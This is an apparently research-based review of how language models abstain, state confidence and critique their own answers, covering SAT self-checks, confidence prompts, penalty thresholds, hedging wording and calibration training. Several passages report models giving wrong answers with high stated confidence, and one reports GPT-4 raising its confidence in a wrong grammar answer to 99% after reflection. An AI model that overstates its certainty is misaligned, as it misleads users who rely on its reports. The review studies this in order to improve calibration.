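The case for self-critique is much stronger when a model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. Stav and colleagues tested this with Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. Each problem lists conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the model has to choose true or false for each letter so that every condition is met. Finding such a solution can be very hard, but the model can check one by going through the list.

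The table shows keep and fix rates calculated from the study's results for SAT, HLE, and the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a reasoning benchmark. The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro for SAT and BBEH, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.

| Model | SAT kept | SAT fixed | BBEH kept | BBEH fixed | HLE kept | HLE fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 94% | 50% | 65% | 12% | 37% | 10% |
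| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 62% | 20% | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 68% | 92% | 11% | 37% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99% | 58% | 77% | 27% | 48% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 100% | 97% | 25% | 73% | 16% |

On SAT, every model kept nearly all its right answers and fixed at least half of its wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro fixed all of its wrong answers, but it had only about seven, while the other models had many more. Solving the problems again probably doesn't explain the high keep rates on its own, because Mistral solved only 35% of the problems at first but kept 94% of those solutions. So the usual trade-off between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones is not inevitable.

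The study also compared 23 kinds of task within BBEH. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how easy each task's answers were to verify. Tasks with higher ratings tended to gain more from self-correction (a correlation of 0.65), while initial accuracy was almost unrelated to the gain (0.05). Accuracy rose by 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4 points on movie recommendations, where there is little to check.

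Some of the gains on BBEH may come from extra reasoning. For the open-ended questions, the first prompt told the model to be "a precise short-answer engine", while later prompts had it look for errors and write out its reasoning.

The SAT results suggest a more promising way to handle abstentions than simply asking the model to reconsider. The model could propose an answer, check it against every condition, and give it only if it passes. An accurate check would reject the wrong candidates, even if most of them were wrong. The same approach could work on logic problems with a list of facts, where the model could check each step of a completed argument. It would help little with a question like what year a bridge opened, because the model could only check its answer against the same memory it used to produce it.

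Such a check would also keep a model from replacing an abstention with an answer when a problem has no solution, since no answer could satisfy all the conditions. Stav and colleagues did not test this. All their SAT problems had solutions, they told the models so in the prompts, and they left out any refusals. The review also required a final answer even when the model couldn't find one that passed.

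## Does asking for a confidence figure change whether the model answers?

Asking a model how sure it is can make it answer questions it would otherwise leave unanswered. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of factual questions when asked for its confidence, but only 25% when not asked. The extra answers were right only slightly more often than wrong. Telling models to act on their confidence, or raising the penalty for errors, barely changed how often they abstained.

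A prompt can ask a model only to state its confidence, or it can also tell the model to use that confidence to decide whether to answer. A third option is to state how many points right answers, errors and abstentions will earn, and leave the model to work out when answering is worthwhile. Many prompts combine these requests, so each row below compares two prompts that differ in only one respect.

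| Change to the prompt | Models | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a confidence figure | GPT-5 mini | Fell from 75% to 44% |
| Tells the model to use its confidence | Ten models | Barely changed |
| Raises the penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points | Ten models | Barely changed |
| Raises the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 points | GPT-5 mini | Stayed at 31% |
| Adds 0.4 points for "I don't know" | GPT-5 mini | Rose from 15% to 31% |
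| Raises the stated threshold from 50% to 90% | 12 small open models | Fell from 24% to 19% |

The results for GPT-5 mini come from Zong and colleagues. Those for ten models come from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and those for small open models come from Moon. All three studies used questions with right answers and recorded whether the model answered or abstained in its first reply. They therefore test what makes a model abstain initially, not whether asking for its confidence afterward gets it to answer.

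### What the confidence request added

The full *I-CALM* prompt has three parts: a request for a confidence between 0 and 1, a scoring rule (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), and a list of five principles, including telling the truth, showing humility and not making assumptions without evidence. After any "I don't know", the model had to add its best guess, so the researchers could see how many right answers it had withheld. They removed one part at a time and ran each version on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions, many about obscure facts.

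Under these payoffs, answering is better than abstaining only if the model has more than a 70% chance of being right. The last column below applies the payoffs to every version, including the one that didn't state them.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among given answers | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 36% | 34 |
| No confidence request | 25% | 26% | 42 |
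| No payoffs | 76% | 43% | 20 |
| No principles | 68% | 42% | 24 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | – | 40 |

Only the version that didn't ask for a confidence figure scored higher than a model that never answers. Asking for one added about 18 right answers and 13 or 14 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 57% of the extra answers were right, well short of the 70% needed to break even.

Zong and colleagues interpret the request for a confidence figure more favourably, as a guard against excessive abstention, and it did help the model choose which questions to answer. Their figures imply that without the request, the model withheld about 88% of its wrong answers but also 58% of its right ones. With it, the model withheld 64% of the wrong answers and only 19% of the right ones. If an abstention scores zero, the extra answers raise the total score when the penalty for a wrong answer is less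 than about 1.3 times the credit for a right one.

In a second comparison, GPT-5 mini also answered more questions when asked for its confidence. It answered 29% when the prompt simply allowed it to say "I don't know", and 76% when the prompt included the confidence request and the principles but not the payoffs. The principles probably don't explain the rise, because adding them to the confidence request and the payoffs lowered the share answered from 68% to 56%. This time, more of the extra answers were wrong than right, with about 26 wrong and 21 right for every 100 questions.

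The figure itself probably didn't cause these changes, because the model had little chance to settle on one before deciding whether to answer. It had to write its answer, or "I don't know", before its confidence, and the researchers had set its reasoning effort to minimal. But being asked for a figure may have contributed, because a confidence field lets a model answer and express doubt at the same time. Without that field, the obvious way to express doubt is to abstain. GPT-5 mini did give many answers with low or medium confidence when the prompt offered no reward for abstaining. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

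The comparison that removes each part covers only one model and one set of questions. There is also some doubt about which model it tested, because an appendix lists GPT-5 mini under the identifier for GPT-5.5.

### Telling models to use their confidence

Wang and colleagues tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, act on the confidence they state. The questions came from HLE, GSM8K, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers asked each model for its best answer and a numerical confidence, and told it that a right answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned nothing and an error carried a penalty. In a second version of the prompt, they also told the model to use this confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain.

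Adding the instruction to use the confidence figure barely changed how often models abstained, and their decisions matched their stated confidence no better. Both versions asked for a figure, so this comparison doesn't show whether asking for one changes whether models answer.

The models also kept answering when the penalty for errors was very high. At a penalty of 10 points, answering is worthwhile only above 91% confidence, and at 100 points only above 99%. Wang and colleagues report average scores on HLE for penalties of 10 or more, dividing each score by one plus the penalty. On that scale, a model that gets every question wrong scores just above −1. GPT-4.1 mini scored −0.85, so it must have got more than 85% of the questions wrong. By the same calculation, even the best of the ten models got more than half of them wrong.

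High stated confidence can't explain all of these answers. GPT-5 nano's confidence averaged 51% in this test, yet it kept answering, and its decisions matched the rule on only 19% of questions at these penalties. Decisions matched the rule much more often at penalties of up to 5 points, but that is weak evidence that models used their confidence, because a model that is 90% sure of nearly everything should answer nearly everything when the break-even point is 83% or less.

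The researchers also applied the rule themselves, withholding any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. This raised every model's score on HLE. GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.69 to nearly zero, but no model did better than zero, the score for always abstaining. The gain therefore came mostly from withholding bad answers, and too few good answers could be identified from the confidence figures to make answering worthwhile. On the easier GPQA questions, applying the rule also raised all ten scores, and nine were above zero.

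The prompt may be part of the problem. Both versions told the model to provide its best answer, which conflicts with an instruction to abstain. Asking for everything at once may also make the task harder. According to Moon, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) found that models made better decisions when they answered, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected score in separate steps. One sentence telling a model to use its confidence may be too little guidance.

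### Announcing penalties and rewards

A reward for abstaining had more effect than a penalty for errors, but the size of the reward hardly mattered. In a version of the *I-CALM* prompt without the principles, adding 0.4 points for "I don't know" raised GPT-5 mini's abstention from 15% to 31%. Increasing that reward from 0.2 to 0.8 points moves the break-even confidence for answering from 60% to 90%, yet abstention rose only from 31% to 35%.

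Zong and colleagues also tried giving 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 point for a right answer, so the best strategy was never to answer. Their published rates imply that GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions. The model seems to have responded to the offer of points for abstaining without calculating whether answering was worthwhile.

Moon gave models the threshold directly, so they didn't have to calculate it. In one prompt, Moon told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below a stated percentage, and that an abstention would earn that percentage of the credit for a right answer. If a model's estimate of its chance of being right stays fixed, raising the threshold should never make it answer a question it declined at a lower threshold. Across five thresholds, however, this happened on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for the final version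 of OLMo 3 7B. Some of these reversals may be noise, or the threshold itself may have changed the model's estimate.

The wording of the rule affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a 75% threshold, the models abstained 10% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 35% under another. When the prompt gave no threshold and just told them to say "I don't know" when they didn't know, they abstained 55% of the time.

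Poor confidence estimates can't fully explain this behaviour. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked the model to give the answer or abstain. The small open models still barely responded to the threshold, averaging 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly). Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But even when the prompt named "I abstain" as a possible reply, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about 3 percentage points.

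Stronger models respond more to explicit thresholds. Moon reports that in tests by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more often as the threshold rose. They still scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, although Gemini 3 Pro came close to zero at 75%. A model can also abstain too often. When Kumaran and colleagues set the threshold at 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions. Announcing a threshold can therefore change how often a model abstains without making it apply the threshold correctly.

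### Does the stated confidence match the decision?

Moon made the models answer every question, then asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In separate runs, the models got the same questions with a confidence threshold for answering and the option to abstain. They answered questions on which their confidence was above the threshold only 6.2 percentage points more often than questions on which it was below, whereas following the threshold exactly would have produced a difference of 100 points.

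One reason is that the models nearly always stated high confidence. Eight of the 12 versions gave a figure of at least 90% for 93% or more of their answers, so the figure did little to distinguish one question from another. The test asked for confidence after the model had answered, so it shows whether confidence and decisions agree, but not whether asking for the figure changes the decision.

The result also depends on what counts as an abstention. The main grader was a language model that read the whole reply. A simpler rule counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "abstain". Under that rule, the models answered the questions above the threshold 3.2 points *less* often than those below it.

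The two methods differ because many abstentions were implicit. The main grader classified 12.7% of replies as declaring an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% as giving no answer without saying so there. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, almost all abstentions were implicit. The main grader is more reliable: it agreed with checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample of replies, against 83.8% for the simple rule. By both methods, the link between stated confidence and decisions to answer or abstain is weak.

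This affects any test of whether asking for a confidence figure stops a model from abstaining. Suppose a model first gives a vague reply without an answer, then names a candidate with 30% confidence. The main grader could count this as a change from abstention to answer, while both replies would count as answers under the simple rule.

### When a confidence statement comes first

A confidence statement could have more influence if the model has it before deciding what to do. Saxena and Upadhyay (*Nudgeability*, 2026) tested this by adding either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" just before the end of a model's reasoning. Everything before the added sentence was identical. The model could then reason further before it answered or called a tool for help.

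The researchers tested nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families on two sets of questions that require several facts. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the models called the tool more often after the sentence expressing doubt than after the one expressing confidence. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

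The sentences often changed the wrong decisions. A change was appropriate if the model switched to calling the tool on a problem it had failed without help, or switched to answering by itself on one it had solved without help. Only 42% of the changes were appropriate, a median of 2 points more than random selection would give. The open models typically solved well over half of the problems without help, so doubt often led them to seek help they didn't need. The comparison with chance is partly unfair to the most responsive models, because a model that follows every sentence changes every decision it can, and so can't choose problems better than random selection would.

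These results fit the steering experiment in which raising Gemma's internal confidence made it abstain less. They also suggest why it may matter whether a model gives its confidence figure before or after deciding to answer. Only a figure written before the decision can affect it, because that figure becomes part of the text the model uses to decide. A model that first writes that it is 95% sure may be more likely to answer, even when the figure is unfounded.

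But Saxena and Upadhyay wrote the confidence statements themselves, and the models never had to assess their own confidence. The main comparison was between confident and doubtful statements, so the 20.6-point difference doesn't show how much a confident statement would change behaviour compared with no statement. Calling a tool isn't quite the same as abstaining, because it gives the model another way to reach an answer. The same model might be less likely to act on a doubtful statement if the alternative to answering were giving up.

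### What a bare request for confidence does

None of these four studies measures the effect of adding only a request for confidence. Zong and colleagues come closest, but their cleanest comparison kept the payoffs and principles in both prompts. Wang and colleagues mention a prompt that asks only for a decision, but both prompts they publish also ask for confidence.

*I-CALM* nearly contains the missing test. One of its baseline prompts allows "I don't know", and another is almost identical but also asks for confidence. Comparing how often GPT-5 mini abstained under each would come close to isolating the effect of asking for confidence. But for the second prompt, Zong and colleagues ranked all the answers by confidence, including best guesses given after an abstention, and kept enough to match the full prompt's coverage. The reported coverage was therefore set by that cut-off and doesn't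 show how often the model chose to answer.

The evidence from GPT-5 mini suggests a confidence request can make a model more likely to answer a factual question. It doesn't show that the request makes the model's position firmer, because an answer given with 30% confidence is still tentative. None of the four studies used contested questions, so they can't show whether asking a neutral model for its confidence would make it take a side.

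## Does the confidence a model states show that its answer is right?

A model's stated confidence is weak evidence that its answer is right, though it better predicts whether the model will stand by that answer. Models state too much confidence on hard questions, and the wording of an ordinary reply seldom shows that the answer is a guess. Training can make stated confidence considerably more accurate, but asking a model to think about its uncertainty has much less effect.

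In most of these studies, models answered questions and either rated their confidence or expressed it through their wording. They were not asked to critique an "I don't know". The studies therefore test whether stated confidence indicates correctness, and their results apply to answers that replace an "I don't know" after self-critique only if models rate their confidence in those answers the same way.

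### Certain, consistent and wrong

Suppose a user asks a model twenty times when a town's bridge opened, and it answers 1931 every time. If it says it is almost certain, that statement faithfully reflects its internal state, but its confidence is misplaced if the bridge opened in 1934. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) estimates internal uncertainty similarly, by checking how consistent a model's repeated replies are.

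Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence in its answers to MMLU-Pro questions from 0 to 100. Of the 296 usable ratings, 292 were 100, but only 60% of the answers were right. When the model later had to choose which answers to show to a user, it showed 94% of its answers on this test, so its behaviour largely matched its stated confidence. But the ratings did not reflect the uncertainty in its token probabilities, which separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80.

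### Predicting the decision better than the truth

Kumaran's experiment used three prompts. The first had the model answer a question. The second included that answer, and the model rated how likely the answer was to be right, either with one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or with a number from 0 to 100. The third included the answer but not the rating, and the model chose whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The first two prompts didn't mention this choice.

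Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each kind of confidence. The first measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the second measures how well it separates the answers a model showed from those it withheld. The gap is the second minus the first, so a positive gap means confidence predicts the model's decision better than it predicts correctness. For Gemma 4's labels on SimpleQA, the AUROC was 0.53 for correctness and 0.80 for the decision, a gap of 0.26 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

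The table gives the results for four models that answered without reasoning first.

| Model and test | Labels: AUROC for correctness | Labels: gap | Token probabilities: AUROC for correctness | Token probabilities: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | +0.23 | 0.62 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.53 | +0.26 | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.59 | +0.12 | 0.74 | +0.10 |
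| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | +0.10 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | +0.12 | 0.67 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | +0.18 | 0.80 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | +0.14 | 0.73 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.71 | −0.05 |

The labels separated right from wrong answers only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, and their gap was always positive. The gap for numerical ratings ranged from −0.05 to +0.25. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better in every row. Kumaran describes the gap for token probabilities as near zero or negative in seven of the eight rows, but in two of them it exceeds 0.05, the level the study treats as meaningful.

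### Could the decision be a simple cut-off?

If ratings predict whether a model withholds an answer much better than they predict whether the answer is right, that doesn't prove the ratings reflect anything besides correctness. Suppose a rating is just a rough estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model withholds every answer it rates below 70. The rating then predicts perfectly which answers the model withholds, but predicts correctness only as well as a rough estimate can.

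To test this explanation, Kumaran used token probabilities as a stand-in for the evidence behind each answer. Kumaran used a regression to predict each rating from the token probabilities, then subtracted the prediction to leave the part of the rating that the probabilities didn't explain. If ratings were just estimates of correctness plus noise, Kumaran argues, this remainder should predict neither correctness nor the decision. For the labels, the remainder predicted the decision in all eight cases, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness about as well as guessing, with a median of 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed what the labels explained from the token probabilities, the probabilities still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

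The test can rule out noise that arises only when the model writes its rating, because such noise couldn't affect a decision in a separate prompt, but it can't rule out a lasting mistake about the answer. A model that had wrongly learned that the bridge opened in 1931 would rate that answer highly and then show it to the user. The remainder of its rating would also predict the decision but not correctness. Kumaran interprets the remainder as readiness to commit, but it could also be mistaken belief in the answer. Either way, part of the rating is unrelated to whether the answer is right, so the difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

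In some cases, the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The subtraction can cause this by itself, although Kumaran treats the reversal as strong evidence against the cut-off explanation. Gemma 4, for example, rated nearly every answer 100, so subtracting the prediction left little more than its token probabilities in reverse order. The remainder's AUROC for correctness was 0.22, close to the 0.20 expected from reversing the token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.80.

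Another analysis avoids this problem by using all the confidence measures together to predict each outcome. Each kind of rating typically accounted for only about 2% of the explained variation in correctness beyond what the other measures explained. For the decision, the more useful kind accounted for a median of 34%. This supports the main finding but doesn't show what the extra part of the rating represents.

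### The models still withheld more wrong answers

Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on both tests, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones. These rates imply that about 80% of the answers it showed were right, compared with 64% of all its answers. Gemma 4 withheld wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones, at 17% compared with 14%.

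About 57% of the answers GPT-4o withheld were right, close to the 60% estimated from the earlier Google DeepMind study. The 57% figure requires fewer assumptions because the model answered every question before it could abstain.

The final prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option. Without this warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%. The labels still had a larger gap than token probabilities in all eight cases, so the warning doesn't explain the main result.

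### Do reasoning models give more useful ratings?

Kumaran repeated the experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 235B, this time with Qwen's reasoning on. Each model took four tests and saw its own reasoning when it rated its answer and decided whether to show that answer. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 model-test pairs, with a median of 0.16.

The AUROC for correctness varied more widely, from 0.54 to 0.78. The best ratings came from gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro, where the AUROC was 0.78 for correctness and 0.96 for the decision. Token probabilities were no longer clearly better than ratings, and they predicted correctness less well in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two. A reasoning model has usually selected an option before it writes its final answer, so the probability of that option can be close to 100% even if its earlier reasoning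 was uncertain. Token probabilities are therefore a poorer measure of the evidence behind the answer.

Good calibration on an easy test can be misleading, as the results for Gemini 3 Flash show. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average, called the expected calibration error, was about 1 percentage point for Gemini on MMLU-Pro. But Gemini got 94% of those questions right, and the study counted "Almost certain" as 95%, so a model with the same accuracy would have had about the same error if it had chosen that label every time. On HLE, where Gemini was right 32% of the time, the error was 48 points.

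### The decision in the model's internal activity

Kumaran also looked at Gemma 4's internal activity just after it answered a SimpleQA question, before it saw the prompt about showing the answer. A simple classifier used this activity to predict the model's later decision about showing the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. A second classifier predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66, and the two relied on almost unrelated patterns. When the model had read the question but not yet answered it, the AUROC for predicting the decision was 0.68. Much of the signal therefore appeared after the model had read the question.

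Some of the difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is unsurprising, because the later decision comes from the same model reading almost the same text, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may not know. It is more interesting that the activity already contained so much information about a decision the model hadn't yet been asked to make.

Kumaran then tested whether the activity linked to stated confidence can change that decision. As in the earlier experiment on Gemma 3, Kumaran steered the model's activity, but this time along a pattern based on Gemma 4's confidence labels, after removing the part shared with token-probability confidence. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it withhold more answers. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already showed about 85% of its answers.

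The pattern specific to token probabilities also affected the decision, so both kinds of confidence seem to influence whether Gemma 4 commits to an answer. This test used only 200 questions and one model. In Gemma 3, the two patterns overlapped too much for Kumaran to separate their effects.

### How overconfident are models?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time.

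The 9-point difference doesn't show that models erred in both directions. They were overconfident on logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and got 58.6% of them right. Most were underconfident on science trivia and reading questions, which they answered correctly more often.

Differences between subjects could explain that pattern, so the researchers also designed a test that changes only the difficulty. They gave models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also stated how likely their guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers compared with the probability from US life tables. Confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the true probability did. Average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range and 80.5% for the 20-year range, while the true probabilities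 were 9.6% and 92.0%.

The reasoning models did much better on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5%, almost the same as the true probability of 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% against a true probability of 52.8%. But estimating a stranger's lifespan mostly requires knowledge of population statistics, so doing it well doesn't show that a model's confidence is accurate when it has to recall a particular fact.

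Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", and kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. Their averages therefore leave out questions on which a model declined to commit. If models tend to abstain on hard questions, their confidence in converted answers may be inflated by more than 9 points. Gemini's large calibration error on HLE suggests that newer models can also be overconfident on hard questions, but none of these studies measured overconfidence on converted answers.

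### Does the wording reveal a guess?

Most users never ask a model for a confidence figure, so they have to judge its confidence from its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues gave five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For instance, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A good reply to the second version would usually ask which chief the user means.

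| | Complete question | Key detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Wrong among given answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |

When a question was missing a necessary detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, 52.0% of their answers were wrong. They hedged these wrong answers only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete questions, and the difference could be chance. The models mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

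Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, but only 2.1% used emphatic words like "definitely". The researchers counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so the 75.3% can include answers that expressed some doubt. The prompt also told models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without a hedge. But hedges were so rare that a user who trusted every answer without one would still accept most of the errors. The wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

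Abstentions are also easy to misclassify. In this study, two people labelled the replies and agreed closely, but both counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers later relabelled 247 replies as abstentions. Without this correction, the models would have appeared to make many more errors and abstain much less often.

#### Does "probably" have a stable meaning?

A model's hedges could still be useful if each phrase consistently reflected the same level of internal confidence, even if people use the phrase differently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. Liu and Cohan told the models to express any uncertainty with at most one hedge per sentence. For each sentence, they sampled more replies to the same question and counted how many contradicted it.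 If 30% did, they put the model's internal confidence in the sentence at 0.7. For each model and dataset, they averaged these scores over all the sentences with a given phrase, such as "I think", to find the level of confidence it reflected.

Within a dataset, these meanings were fairly stable. When the researchers used them to estimate confidence in new sentences, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When they applied the meanings from one dataset to another, the average error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The same phrase can therefore express different levels of confidence in different tasks.

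Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When the researchers excluded sentences without a hedge, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges may therefore be more informative than whether it says "probably" or "I think". This study measured faithfulness, so even a phrase with a perfectly stable rank could accompany an answer that the model consistently gets wrong.

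### Training models to state better confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that earn a reward. When developers train models to reason, they often use the same all-or-nothing scoring as the benchmarks that reward guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, at MIT, changed the reward to include the model's stated confidence:

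reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%.

The first term is needed because a reward for calibration alone would give a perfect score to a model that deliberately gave wrong answers and stated 0% confidence. The combined reward gives that strategy a score of zero, so the model still does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The formula also gives the model no reason to abstain, because even a poor guess scores slightly above zero on average if the stated confidence matches its chance of being right. It therefore encourages a model to answer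 and state low confidence when it is unsure, which leaves a user or a program to decide which answers to discard.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked the passages needed to answer them. They also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, to test whether prompting alone could help.

| Training and prompt | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other tests |
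|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Calibration reward, without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Calibration reward, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The analysis prompt is the part of this study closest to self-critique. In the model with ordinary training, the prompt reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training with the new reward reduced the error to 0.09 without the analysis and to 0.03 when it was included, with little loss of accuracy.

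The model's stated confidence was still only a moderately good guide to which answers were wrong. On HotpotQA, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. On the other tests, the average calibration error remained 21 percentage points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

#### Training for faithful confidence

Liu and colleagues, at Yale and Google, trained models mainly to report their own internal confidence. The model wrote several replies to each question and gave every sentence a confidence score. The researchers estimated its internal confidence from how consistent the replies were and rewarded scores close to that estimate. They also rewarded accuracy and calibration.

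The new part of the method, metacognitive feedback, also asked the model to predict how faithful its scores were. Replies with more faithful scores than average received extra weight in training, up to twice as much when the model's prediction was accurate. This was meant to teach the model to recognise when it was reporting its confidence well.

The researchers trained each model on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested it on ten datasets. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.60 to 0.84, and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. Without the extra weighting, the same training raised Llama to 0.77 but lowered Qwen to 0.51, so the weighting mattered much more for Qwen.

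More faithful confidence wasn't always a better guide to correctness. The researchers also measured the squared difference between a model's internal confidence and whether its answer was right, where lower is better. With the feedback, this error fell from 0.26 to 0.19 in Qwen but rose from 0.20 to 0.26 in Llama, even though the feedback made Llama report its internal confidence more faithfully.

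## Can self-critique make a model surer without making it more often right?

Yes, though it depends on the model and the review prompt. When GPT-4 Turbo reflected on its answers to two sets of exam questions, its average confidence rose by 7 to 8 percentage points, while its accuracy rose by about half a point or less. Some other models became less sure after reviewing their answers, especially when prompted to look for faults. Lower confidence is useful only if the drop is mainly on wrong answers, which is often not the case.

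A review creates false certainty if it raises a model's average confidence by more than its accuracy, or if it makes the model surer of answers that are wrong. Suppose a model is 80% confident on average and right 70% of the time. If a review raises these figures to 90% and 80%, the model has good reason to be surer, and the gap is still 10 points. If confidence rises to 90% but accuracy stays at 70%, the gap doubles to 20 points. The average can hide the second kind of false certainty, because a model could become surer of its wrong answers and less sure of its right ones while its average confidence stays the same.

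Both tests require confidence figures from before and after the self-critique. Nearly all the studies that report these figures ask models to critique answers rather than abstentions, so they test whether self-critique makes stated confidence less trustworthy, but not whether it leads a model to answer after first abstaining.

### A wrong answer at 90%, 95% and 99%

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection*, give an example from an English grammar test. Someone asks "Linda, may I know ___?" and Linda replies that she is going to the countryside to visit her uncle. The correct answer is "how you plan to spend your weekends", but GPT-4 chose "when you are leaving for the countryside", with 90% confidence. After reflecting, it kept this answer and raised its confidence to 95%. Next, the prompt said that a classmate preferred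 another option, which was also wrong. GPT-4 rejected the suggestion and raised its confidence to 99%, so only the first increase came from reflection alone.

The averages follow the same pattern as the example, which proves little by itself. The table covers the runs in which the prompt contained no suggestion from anyone else and the model answered, then reflected once.

| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
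|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, grammar | 91.1% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Chinese law | 33.4% | 33.6% | 84.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, grammar | 57.0% | 56.3% | 87.5% | 92.6% |
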